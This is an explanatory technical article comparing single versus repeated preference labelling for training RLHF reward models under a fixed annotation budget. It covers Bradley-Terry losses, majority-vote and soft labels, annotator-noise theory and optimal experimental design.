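# Reward models trained on several labels per pair or one: comparisons under a fixed annotation budget

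## Reward models, preference labels and the fixed budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising a text or answering an open question, where people can recognise a good response more easily than they can specify one. Having people rate every response a model produces during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a reward model, which can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. With a fixed annotation budget, developers can collect one judgement on each of many pairs of responses, or several judgements on each of fewer pairs. Researchers disagree about which choice produces the better reward model.

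### From preference pairs to a policy

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. A label is one annotator's verdict on one pair, and in its simplest form it records which response won but not by how much.

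In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used such labels to train a better summariser of Reddit posts. They sampled pairs of summaries from several sources and sent them to labellers. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the result to score the preferred summary higher. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser itself, called the policy, to write summaries with high scores.

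The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which still underlies the most common training objective for reward models according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model assumes that an annotator prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

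Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a widening gap moves it towards 0 or 1. The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if the annotator chooses B. The less expected label, B, also has a larger effect on training, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.73 for a B label and 0.27 for an A label, with opposite signs. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probability, the losses or the slopes, since comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and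 colleagues point out.

Each annotator gives a definite answer, so it is less obvious what the Bradley-Terry probability refers to. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the usual interpretation, in which each response has a fixed underlying value. An annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. If the difference between an annotator's two biases has a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The model is then an assumption about the preference share, p, which is the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the pool prefers the first response.

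Sun and colleagues also contrast reward modelling with the formula's older use, ranking competitors. A public leaderboard of chatbots used about 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 systems, an average of more than 26,000 per system, while a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. A reward model can work with so few because it computes scores from features of the text, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses in other pairs. Labels on different pairs therefore support one another, and no single pair needs a precise measurement. If the model had to estimate each response's score separately, one label per pair would hardly be a serious option.

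Stiennon and colleagues then trained the policy by rewarding each summary with its reward model score minus a penalty that grew as the policy's output probabilities moved away from those of the model it started from. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. A simpler procedure skips this training, samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters for that choice, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. The size of the gaps between scores also matters when the policy is trained with the penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

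Reward models can be evaluated on held-out accuracy and calibration. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen pairs on which the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the test label. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match the shares of annotators who prefer each response. If two thirds of annotators prefer one response in each pair and the model predicts 0.95 for that response, it can have perfect held-out accuracy but poor calibration.

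### What a budget buys

The annotation budget, B, is the total number of labels bought. With n pairs and m labels on each,

B = n × m.

Single labelling means m = 1, and repeated labelling means m greater than 1. A budget of 12,000 labels allows the following designs:

| Labels per pair (m) | Pairs (n) | Total labels (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 12,000 |

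*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that each annotated preference pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. If those figures hold for a single label, 12,000 labels would cost between $1,200 and $8,400 and take between 33 and 1,000 hours. The identity leaves out the cost of producing the pairs. That cost is probably small when models write the responses and prompts are plentiful, but it favours repeated labelling when prompts are scarce or experts have to write them.

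Single labelling is more common in practice. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison "to maximize label throughput", and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as typical of large-scale RLHF. Some public datasets instead collect several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 preference pairs, each labelled by four annotators, for a total of 41,844 labels. The same number of labels could have covered four times as many pairs.

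### One pair, three verdicts

Suppose three annotators judge the same pair and answer A, A, B. A developer can train the reward model on these labels in three ways.

The majority-vote label is A. The vote for B is discarded, and the pair enters training as one example labeled A, just as if a single annotator had chosen A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, call this kind of label a hard label. An even number of annotators can tie, in which case the developer needs a tie-breaking rule, such as a coin toss.

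The soft label is 2/3, the share of annotators who preferred A. The pair is still one example, but its loss is now two thirds of the loss for an A verdict plus one third of the loss for a B verdict. This doesn't require a new kind of loss function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short video clips, using a loss whose target could be split between the two options. They split the target when a person called two clips equally good.

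Separate labels keep all three verdicts as training examples of their own, two with target A and one with target B.

With the scores from the earlier example, where the reward model gives A a probability of 0.73, the three treatments work out like this:

| Treatment of A, A, B | Training examples | Loss on the pair | Prediction for A with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote label | 1 | 0.31 | as close to 1 as possible |
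| Soft label | 1 | 0.65 | 2/3 |
| Separate labels | 3 | 1.94 (0.65 per label) | 2/3 |

The last column matters most. Taken alone, the majority-vote label pushes the score gap upwards without limit, exactly as verdicts of A, A, A would. The soft label and the separate labels both have their lowest loss at a gap of 0.69, where the predicted probability is 2/3. Their losses differ only by a constant factor if every pair has the same number of labels, but they weight pairs differently when the number varies. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, separate labels give a pair with five verdicts more weight than a pair with three, while soft labels weight the two equally. Separate copies of a pair can also fall into different training batches, so training may proceed slightly differently even when the total loss is the same.

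### Three comparisons that look alike

Experiments on repeated labels vary different things, and readers can easily take one kind for another. With 4,000 pairs and three annotators each as the repeated design, the possibilities are these:

| Comparison | One side | Other side | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 4,000 pairs, three labels each, combined | the same labels, kept separate | 12,000 against 12,000 |
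| Added labels | 4,000 pairs, one label each | the same pairs, three labels each | 4,000 against 12,000 |
| Fixed budget | 12,000 pairs, one label each | 4,000 pairs, three labels each | 12,000 against 12,000 |

Only the fixed-budget comparison shows how to spend a given sum on annotation. In a treatment comparison, both sides use the same pairs, and the buyer has already paid for repeated labels. In an added-labels comparison, one side costs three times as much as the other.

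Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, once on aggregated labels and once on every annotator's label as a separate example, and tested both on 500 held-out pairs. Accuracy was 66.3% with aggregated labels and 64.8% with separate ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With so few test pairs, differences this small could easily be chance. Fang and colleagues found that soft labels produced smaller score gaps than majority-vote labels, as expected from the arithmetic above. Neither experiment included a reward model trained on more pairs with one label each, so we can't tell from either whether repeated labelling was worth the money.

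Comparing ways to train on repeated labels is still useful for designing a fair test of single against repeated labelling. If majority voting discards useful information, an experimenter who compares 12,000 single labels with 4,000 majority-vote labels may find that single labelling does better because of how the repeated labels were used in training, and wrongly attribute the result to the repetition itself.

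Kaufmann and colleagues tested the effect of adding labels to the same pairs in MultiPref. They trained a baseline reward model on one verdict drawn at random from each pair's four. They trained another on the mean of all four as a soft label, with slight preferences counting half as much as clear ones. Over 30 random splits of the data, the model trained on all four verdicts did 0.3 percentage points better on held-out MultiPref pairs and 0.4 points worse on RewardBench 2, a separate public benchmark for reward models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

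A null result like this is more informative about the budget question than a positive one would be. If four labels per pair do no better than one on the same pairs, and extra pairs do no harm, then the buyer loses nothing by spending the other three labels on new pairs. Extra pairs seem to have done no harm here. In the same experiments, as the training set grew from a tenth of its size to the whole, the baseline's RewardBench 2 score rose from 33.2% to 52.6%, while its accuracy on MultiPref stayed near 71%. If the extra labels had helped, the budget question would have stayed open, because spending them on new pairs might have helped more. However, the null result covers only one soft-label recipe on one dataset, and Kaufmann and colleagues take it as a sign of how hard soft labels are to use well.

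A fixed-budget comparison should use the same source of pairs, the same annotators and the same test labels for both reward models. If the experimenter combines the repeated labels, the model trained on one label per pair has 12,000 training examples and the other has 4,000, so an equal number of passes through the data gives them unequal amounts of training.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simplified setting in which all labellers apply the same linear rule with the same logistic noise. When there are many examples and every label is used separately in training, the error in the learned rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), where n is the number of pairs and m is the number of labels per pair. The budget fixes nm, so in this setting the split between pairs and repeat labels makes no difference. Any advantage for one design must come from a difference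 between real annotation and this setting.

### Annotator error and real difference in preference

Labellers in the summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time. A split vote can come from mistakes or from real differences in preference. Everyone in the pool might prefer A on careful reading, but some might misread the prompt or click the wrong button. Or a third of the pool might really prefer B, perhaps because they like shorter answers. Both can produce the votes A, A, B, and the three votes alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Asking the same people again would help, since someone who made a mistake will often correct it and someone with a settled taste will repeat their choice. With one label per pair, no individual pair shows disagreement, although the reward model can still learn about it from labels that conflict across similar pairs.

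The Bradley-Terry model does not separate the two sources either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists fatigue, ambiguity, expertise and disagreement about values among the influences on real labels, and treats the model as a convenient approximation to all of them. Christiano and colleagues accounted for error separately by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes even when one option is far better. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to individual preference.

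Which source dominates is an empirical question, but what the reward model should learn from a split vote also depends on why the developer consulted annotators. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. If they stand in for the system's designers, a dissenting vote is noise and a yes-or-no aggregate is usually appropriate. If they supply evidence, a majority verdict is defensible for a plain fact, but for a community's standards the quantity to estimate is the proportion of votes. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, the choice of aggregate is a question of fairness, and majority rule is only a starting point. When a developer wants the preference share but trains on majority votes, a budget for more labels does not correct the mistaken target.

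There are three views on how to spend a fixed annotation budget. Proponents of single labelling argue that labelling a new pair adds more than relabelling an old one, because it gives the reward model new prompts and responses. Proponents of combining labels argue that a single label is too often wrong, and that fewer, more reliably labelled pairs make better training data. Proponents of keeping every label also support buying repeated labels, but they oppose replacing them with a majority vote because the reward model needs information about how annotators disagreed.

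## The case for labelling more pairs once each

A reward model combines evidence from similar pairs, so one wrong label among thousands barely changes its scores. Proponents of single labelling conclude that money spent on making individual labels reliable is mostly wasted.

The most complete defence of this position comes from image classification. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, asked how to divide a fixed number of labels when annotators differ in reliability and unlabelled images are free. They recommended one label per image, under conditions that matter for reward models.

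### Judging annotators without overlapping labels

People usually buy several labels per item to find out which annotators are reliable. If four people call a picture a cat and a fifth calls it a ship, the fifth is probably careless. Expectation maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene applied to this problem in 1979, alternates between estimating the correct answers from the annotators' estimated reliability and estimating their reliability from those answers. With one label per image, the annotators' answers can't be compared, so EM rates every annotator as perfect.

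Khetan and colleagues use a classifier's predictions in place of labels from other annotators. They first train the classifier on the raw labels. They then treat its predictions on the training images as provisional answers and record, for each annotator, how often the labels match and which classes the annotator confuses. They use Bayes' rule to convert these counts into a probability for each possible class of an image, given its label and the annotator who supplied it. Finally, they retrain the classifier, weighting the loss for each class by its probability. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

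This works as long as the classifier does not memorise its training labels, since random mistakes are unrelated to the content of the images. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. An annotator who is always right will agree with it 90% of the time, and one who guesses will agree half the time. If each gives 500 labels, the first will match the classifier about 450 times and the second about 250 times, a difference far too large to be luck.

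The first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 100 simulated annotators. Each annotator had a 20% chance of always being right and otherwise picked classes at random, so about 28% of labels were correct on average. Under a fixed budget, the new method had its lowest test error at one label per image. The result was the same on ImageNet, where 1,000 simulated annotators gave 1.2 million labels, spread in ways that ranged from one label on each of 1.2 million images to nine labels on each of 133,000.

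The third dataset, MS-COCO, had real annotators, who marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph. With a budget of 35,000 labels and between one and seven labels per image, single labelling again performed best. In a separate comparison, Khetan and colleagues gave every method all nine labels on each training image. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.433 for majority voting, 0.447 for EM and 0.451 for their method. When each image has many labels, the classifier adds little to what can be learned by comparing annotators with one another.

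These comparisons do fix the budget, but they do not favour single labelling under every training method. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with standard EM improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though the number of images fell. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for who gave a label, so an ordinary reward model trained on single labels resembles this weaker baseline more than the new method. However, few annotation projects have a workforce in which four out of five people guess at random, and repeated labelling should help less when most annotators are competent.

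A developer could adopt the method by recording who gave each label. Fewer than 20 trained people did the annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. With a pool of that size, a budget of 12,000 labels comes to more than 600 per person, compared with 500 per simulated annotator on CIFAR-10. The harder problem is that a preference may have no correct label, unlike a photograph of a cat. An annotator who consistently prefers shorter answers would disagree with a reward model fitted to everyone else's labels, and the method would rate that person as unreliable.

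### The accuracy threshold

Khetan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far their classifier's error rate can exceed that of the best classifier of its type. For yes-or-no questions and equally accurate annotators, the bound depends on the labelling design through

√m / ((1 − 2e) × √B),

where e is the average probability that Bayes' rule still assigns to the wrong answer after m labels. If annotators are right with probability a, a single label leaves e = 2a(1 − a). A right label leaves probability 1 − a on the wrong answer, and a wrong label leaves a on it. More labels per question reduce e, which lowers the bound, but they also raise √m because the budget then covers fewer questions.

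Which effect is larger depends on a. The table shows √m / (1 − 2e), where lower values are better. These values come from their formula without its small correction for errors in estimating the annotators' accuracy.

| Annotator accuracy | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |
| 0.825 | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

One label and three labels give almost the same bound at 0.825, the threshold that Khetan and colleagues report. Above it, single labelling has the lowest bound.

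Human preference labels may be close to this line. Labellers in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of about 83% if they were all equally accurate on every pair and made their mistakes independently (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). But real pairs vary in difficulty, which Khetan and colleagues leave out of their model.

The threshold is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares upper bounds, and the design with the lower bound can still have the higher error. With 100 annotators and 95% confidence, the theorem also requires close to five million labels, a hundred times the number used on CIFAR-10. The experiments are better evidence, and in them single labelling did better at accuracies far below 0.825, provided that the new method was used for training.

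### A fixed budget when annotators disagree honestly

The model of Cheng and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026, fits preferences better, because competent annotators who share one linear rule can still disagree. For a preference pair, the rule puts weights on the differences between the two responses, such as how much longer or more polite one is. Writing x for those differences and θ for the weights,

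p = σ(θ · x),

which is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear score.

The weights have a direction and a length. The direction settles which response ranks higher in every pair, so it is all that matters for held-out accuracy. The length determines how far the predicted probabilities lie from one half. Cheng and colleagues work out how much the estimated direction would vary if someone repeated the whole data collection, assuming normally distributed features, many pairs and a training loss that matches the way annotators really answer. (When the loss does not match, majority votes can overtake separate labels on the same pairs.) The variance is proportional to

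- 1/(nm) with separate labels
- 1/(n√m) with majority-vote labels.

For a fixed number of pairs, both designs improve with more labels per pair, but majority voting improves more slowly. Going from 25 to 100 labels per pair cuts the variance to a quarter with separate labels, but only to half with majority votes.

Cheng and colleagues do not impose a budget. The next step is a derivation from their results: substitute n = B/m.

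- Separate labels: 1/(nm) = 1/B
- Majority-vote labels: 1/(n√m) = √m/B

The first line is the earlier result that the split makes no difference when labels stay separate. In the second line, m is in the numerator, so a developer who combines labels by voting loses precision as m increases. Under a fixed budget, going from 25 labels per pair to 100 doubles the variance.

The factor of √m is lost because the outcome of most majority votes is almost certain in advance. When 100 people judge a pair, the majority is practically certain to choose A whether 70% or 80% of the pool prefers it, so the vote carries almost no information about which share is correct. The vote could go either way only when p is within about 1/√m of one half. About 1/√m of all pairs in this setting fall in that range, and the labels on the rest are largely wasted. Cheng and colleagues show that no other way of fitting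 the votes achieves a faster rate, so the loss comes from the votes themselves.

The disadvantage of voting also depends on how common close calls are. Cheng and colleagues describe this with a noise exponent, β. The share of pairs for which p lies within a small distance ε of one half shrinks in proportion to ε^β as ε shrinks. With β = 1, the case above, halving ε halves the share. With β = 2, it cuts the share to a quarter, so close calls are rare. With β near 0, close calls remain common even when ε is very small.

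In the general case the variance with majority votes is proportional to 1/(n × m^(1 − β/2)). The same substitution gives m^(β/2)/B under a fixed budget, and quadrupling the labels per pair then multiplies the variance by 2^β:

| β | Close calls | Effect of four times as many labels per pair, same budget |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very common | variance barely changes |
| 0.5 | common | variance × 1.41 |
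| 1 | as with normally distributed features | variance × 2 |
| 2 | rare | variance × 4 |

At β = 2, adding voters to the same pairs no longer helps, even when the labels are free. Above 2 it does harm, because the votes become so consistent that a linear rule can separate them almost perfectly, which makes logistic regression unstable. Two responses sampled from the same language model are often similar in quality, so preference data may have many close comparisons and a fairly small β. Voting would then do less harm than it does with easy image labels.

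### What a majority of three keeps

These rates hold as m becomes large, so they are a poor guide to the three or five labels per pair that annotation projects usually buy. For small numbers, we can calculate the loss exactly, using the Fisher information of a majority vote, which Cheng and colleagues give. Fisher information measures how strongly data constrain an unknown quantity, and doubling it allows an estimate with half the variance.

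For an outcome that occurs with probability Q, the information about p is the squared slope of Q with respect to p, divided by Q(1 − Q). A single label has Q = p and a slope of 1, so its information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and three independent labels carry 3/(p(1 − p)). A majority of three favours A when all three annotators choose A or exactly two do:

Q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³, with slope 6p(1 − p).

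Dividing the information in the vote by the information in the three labels gives the share that survives:

share kept = 12p³(1 − p)³ / (Q(1 − Q)).

Take p = 0.9. Then p(1 − p) is 0.09 and its cube is 0.000729, so the top of the fraction is 0.00875. Q is 0.972, so the bottom is 0.972 × 0.028 = 0.0272. The share kept is 0.32. Repeating the calculation for closer pairs gives:

| Preference share (p) | Chance that the majority prefers A (Q) | Information kept | Worth of the vote, in single labels |
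|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 0.72 | 0.81 | 64% | 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 32% | 0.96 |

On a pair with a preference share p of 0.9, a majority vote of three annotators carries slightly less information about p than one annotator's label, even though it takes two more labels. If p rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the chance that the majority prefers A rises only from 0.94 to 0.99, whereas the chance that a single annotator prefers A rises by ten points.

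People use voting because it makes each label more accurate. In the table, at p = 0.72, a voted label agrees with the pool's preference 81% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. But a voted label costs three times as much, and the same money would buy single labels on three comparable pairs, which together carry 3 units of information compared with 1.91 for the voted label.

The loss comes from taking a majority vote, not from labelling a pair more than once. Three separate labels on one pair keep all the information, and so does a soft label when every pair has the same number of annotators. In this calculation, single labelling therefore clearly beats majority voting but only ties with separate labels.

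### What new pairs add

To break that tie, proponents of single labelling point out that the 1/B result depends on having many more pairs than features. A reward model's final layer may have 4,096 features. With 12,000 labels and five on each pair, the developer has 2,400 pairs, too few to determine 4,096 weights even if the preference share of every pair were known exactly. Single labelling gives 12,000 pairs, which is enough in principle. In practice, training adds constraints that let a model learn from fewer pairs than it has weights, but the model also has to learn which features matter, and for that it needs varied text.

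*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) proves that averaging several independent labels on each item can only tighten a standard bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The proof compares equal numbers of items, so the repeated labels add to the total cost. The paper also notes a general trade-off: under a fixed budget, a buyer must weigh that gain against labelling more distinct items.

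The MultiPref experiments are consistent with this argument, since extra pairs raised the score on an outside benchmark and extra labels on the same pairs did not. However, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no gain, while adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. That experiment did not vary the number of labels per pair, but it rules out the claim that any additional pair is worth having.

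### Free pairs, independent labels and one scoring rule

Khetan and colleagues recommend single labelling only when unlabelled examples cost almost nothing. For language models they often do cost very little, except when experts have to write the prompts. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the observation that human labels are often much more expensive than further model responses.

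The results of Cheng and colleagues also require labels to be independent given the pair, so that one annotator's label does not help predict another's. Annotators who share a weakness violate this condition. For example, all three people who read a response may believe a confident falsehood in it. When labels on a pair have a correlation of c beyond what the features explain, the average of m labels is as precise as that of m / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.3, three labels are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Such correlation strengthens the case for single labelling, because labels on different pairs do not share the peculiarities of one pair.

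An annotator can also make systematic errors, for example by tending to pick whichever response appears first. If each person gives the same number of labels under both designs, the amount of such error is the same, but overlapping labels make it easier to detect. A developer can find the habit by comparing annotators' labels on the same pairs, whereas with single labels they need a method such as that of Khetan and colleagues.

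The assumption that all annotators share one scoring rule is the least realistic for preferences, but single labelling does not strictly need it. If the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random, each label is still a random draw from the pool and favours the first response with probability p, whatever mix of tastes produces p. But if lawyers label all the legal questions and programmers label all the code, the developer cannot use single labels to tell an occupation's taste from the demands of the subject.

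When annotators' tastes differ, the formula that links p to the scores can fail. Suppose half the pool sees a score gap of 2 in favour of A and the other half sees a gap of 1 in favour of B. Their probabilities of choosing A are 0.88 and 0.27, so p is about 0.57. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.30 produces that share, but the average of the two groups' gaps is 0.50. Across many pairs, no single set of weights will reproduce every preference share exactly. The 1/B result no longer applies, and neither does the guarantee that keeping repeated labels separate is the best way to use them.

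### When repeating a pair is the better purchase

In one setting, the best design can buy many labels for the same pair, even though labels are accurate enough and pairs are free. In this setting, the reward is a linear function of a few known features, and the buyer can choose which pairs to label.

Some pairs are much more informative to label than others. In a linear Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p) and grows with the square of the difference in features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) illustrates this with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which teaches us little about either player. For pairs with the same difference in features, a label on a pair with p = 0.5 carries about 25 times as much information as one on a pair with p = 0.99. A second label on an informative pair can therefore teach us more than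 a first label on an uninformative one.

The theory of optimal experimental design turns this into a procedure for dividing a budget. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which labelling everything equally works very badly. Each question has two answers, and an annotator rates both. In all but one question, the first answer has only feature 1 and the second has only feature 3. In the remaining question, the first answer has only feature 2.

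Suppose there are 1,000 questions, only one of which bears on feature 2, and a budget for 1,000 ratings. The optimal design asks that question 500 times and divides the other 500 ratings among the rest. Compared with asking every question once, this cuts the variance of the estimated weight on feature 2 by a factor of 500 and only doubles the variance for feature 1. Repetition helps here because the other 999 questions have identical features, so asking each of them once already amounts to repeated labelling of one question.

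Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that with d features, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct questions, no matter how many are available. With 10 features that is at most 55 questions, so a budget of 12,000 could be used up by asking each about 218 times. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply similar reasoning to preference pairs. Before any labelling, their algorithm gives each candidate pair a weight based on its features, which determines proportionally how many times the pair is sent to annotators. They prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a better result in the worst case.

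This is a sound objection to the claim that a new pair is always worth more than another label on an old one, but its force depends on the number of features. With 100 features, the limit is 5,050 pairs, so a budget of 12,000 labels would allow more than two per pair. With 2,048 features, the limit is about 2.1 million pairs, far more than the budget could cover even once, so the theorem gives no reason to label any pair twice. The theorem also shows only that a design with few pairs can be optimal. A design that spreads the labels over more pairs with the same features may do equally well.

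The assumption of known features matters even more. Scheid and colleagues suggest taking the features from a trained model with its last layer removed and treating the reward as linear in them. If those features omit something people care about, such as whether a citation is real, no number of labels on a few chosen pairs will reveal the omission. A developer who trains the whole reward model is trying to learn the missing features, and pairs that look redundant under the old features may be the ones needed to learn them.

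Han and colleagues tested these ideas on real language models. In their theory, the buyer draws pairs at random from an optimised distribution, so the same pair can be drawn more than once. When they selected from a fixed pool of comparisons in the experiments, they drew without replacement. In one test they chose 175 film-review prompts from 1,000, with one comparison each, and in another they chose 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from the 160,800 in a pool from Anthropic's dataset of conversations. They trained policies directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. In both tests the chosen pairs produced better policies than the same number of arbitrary ones, as judged by a sentiment classifier for the film reviews and by GPT-4.1 for the conversations. The gain came from choosing better pairs to label once, and neither test tried spending part of the budget on second labels.

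## The case for combining several labels into one

A vote among several annotators is usually right more often than any one of them. Proponents of combining labels conclude that a smaller set of reliable examples can train a better reward model than a larger set of doubtful ones. In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons enough people had judged, a single labeller agreed with the researchers' own choice 72% of the time, while the most common answer among three labellers agreed with it 77% of the time.

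### How much error a vote removes

Suppose every pair has a better response, and each annotator identifies it with probability a, independently of the others. With an odd number of labels m, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ C(m, i) × a^(m − i) × (1 − a)^i, summed over i from 0 to (m − 1)/2.

Here i is the number of wrong labels, and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose which labels are wrong. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), an early study of repeated labelling, used this formula to find where extra labels are most useful.

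| Annotator accuracy (a) | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The benefit of adding labels diminishes quickly when annotators are accurate. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, going from three labels to eleven raises the majority vote's accuracy by less than three percentage points. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. If three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time.

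By this arithmetic, three labels that each match the researchers 72% of the time should together match them about 81% of the time, but the observed figure was 77%. Shared errors are one possible reason, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters make. If the second and third annotators repeated the first one's answer on half of the pairs, the majority would match the researchers 76% of the time.

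Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose annotators are right 94% of the time on half of the pairs and 50% on the other half, which still averages 72%. A majority vote of three raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but leaves the hard half at 50%, so the average reaches only 74%. Difficulty did vary in the summarisation data, where agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest labellers on the easiest.

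The researchers' own choices were noisy too. On a different subset of comparisons, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points). If the same rate applies here, and errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, each researcher is right about 84% of the time and each labeller about 82%. A vote of three labellers would then be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher's choice only 78% of the time. The true improvement in the labels could therefore be closer to ten points than to five, and shared errors and uneven difficulty may have reduced it only slightly.

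The case for combining labels assumes that each pair has a right answer. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from oversights, though discussion can also make people conform. Some comparisons also involve a real trade-off. In one, the post was by a bride-to-be who dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother. Summary A misstated what she was doubtful about, while summary B was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose A and three chose B, but a majority-vote label would record only that A won.

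Even so, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, and drew only 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to check how well labellers agreed. Removing doubtful labels generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers with poorer agreement rates did not help either. These experiments removed labels rather than correcting them by vote, but they are still evidence against the idea that noisy labels spoil a dataset.

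### Another label or another example

More accurate labels are useful only if they produce a better model than labeling additional examples would have. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 standard classification datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated annotators of a fixed accuracy, trained decision trees on the resulting labels and measured the trees' accuracy against the true labels of unseen examples.

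One set of experiments started with a small set of labelled examples and compared relabelling them with buying the same number of labels for new examples. Only the labels cost money; the examples were free. On a dataset about mushrooms, with 100 starting examples and annotators who were right 60% of the time, relabelling produced the more accurate decision tree. With 50 starting examples and annotators who were right 80% of the time, labelling new examples did better, because relabelling soon made the 50 labels almost perfect and the tree could then improve only with more examples.

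Relabelling is therefore worthwhile when labels are very noisy and the model has already seen enough examples that another one adds little. Preference labels do not seem to be that noisy, since the summarisation figures imply an accuracy slightly above 80%. Whether another example adds much depends on what the developer wants from the reward model. The MultiPref experiments suggest that new pairs can still help with unfamiliar prompts when they no longer help with familiar ones.

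Whether combining labels helps also depends on the kind of model. A decision tree bases each prediction on a small group of training examples, so a few wrong labels can change it, whereas a reward model draws on many similar pairs at once. This difference may help explain why Khetan and colleagues, who trained neural networks and estimated each annotator's reliability, found single labelling best even with far worse annotators.

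Collecting several labels per example becomes more attractive when the examples themselves cost money, as preference pairs do when experts write the prompts. If obtaining an example costs three times as much as labelling it, an example with one label costs four units and an example with five labels costs eight. Moving from one label to five then halves the number of examples a fixed budget can buy, whereas it would cut the number by four fifths if examples were free. At these prices, with annotators who were right 60% of the time, majority voting beat single labelling on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

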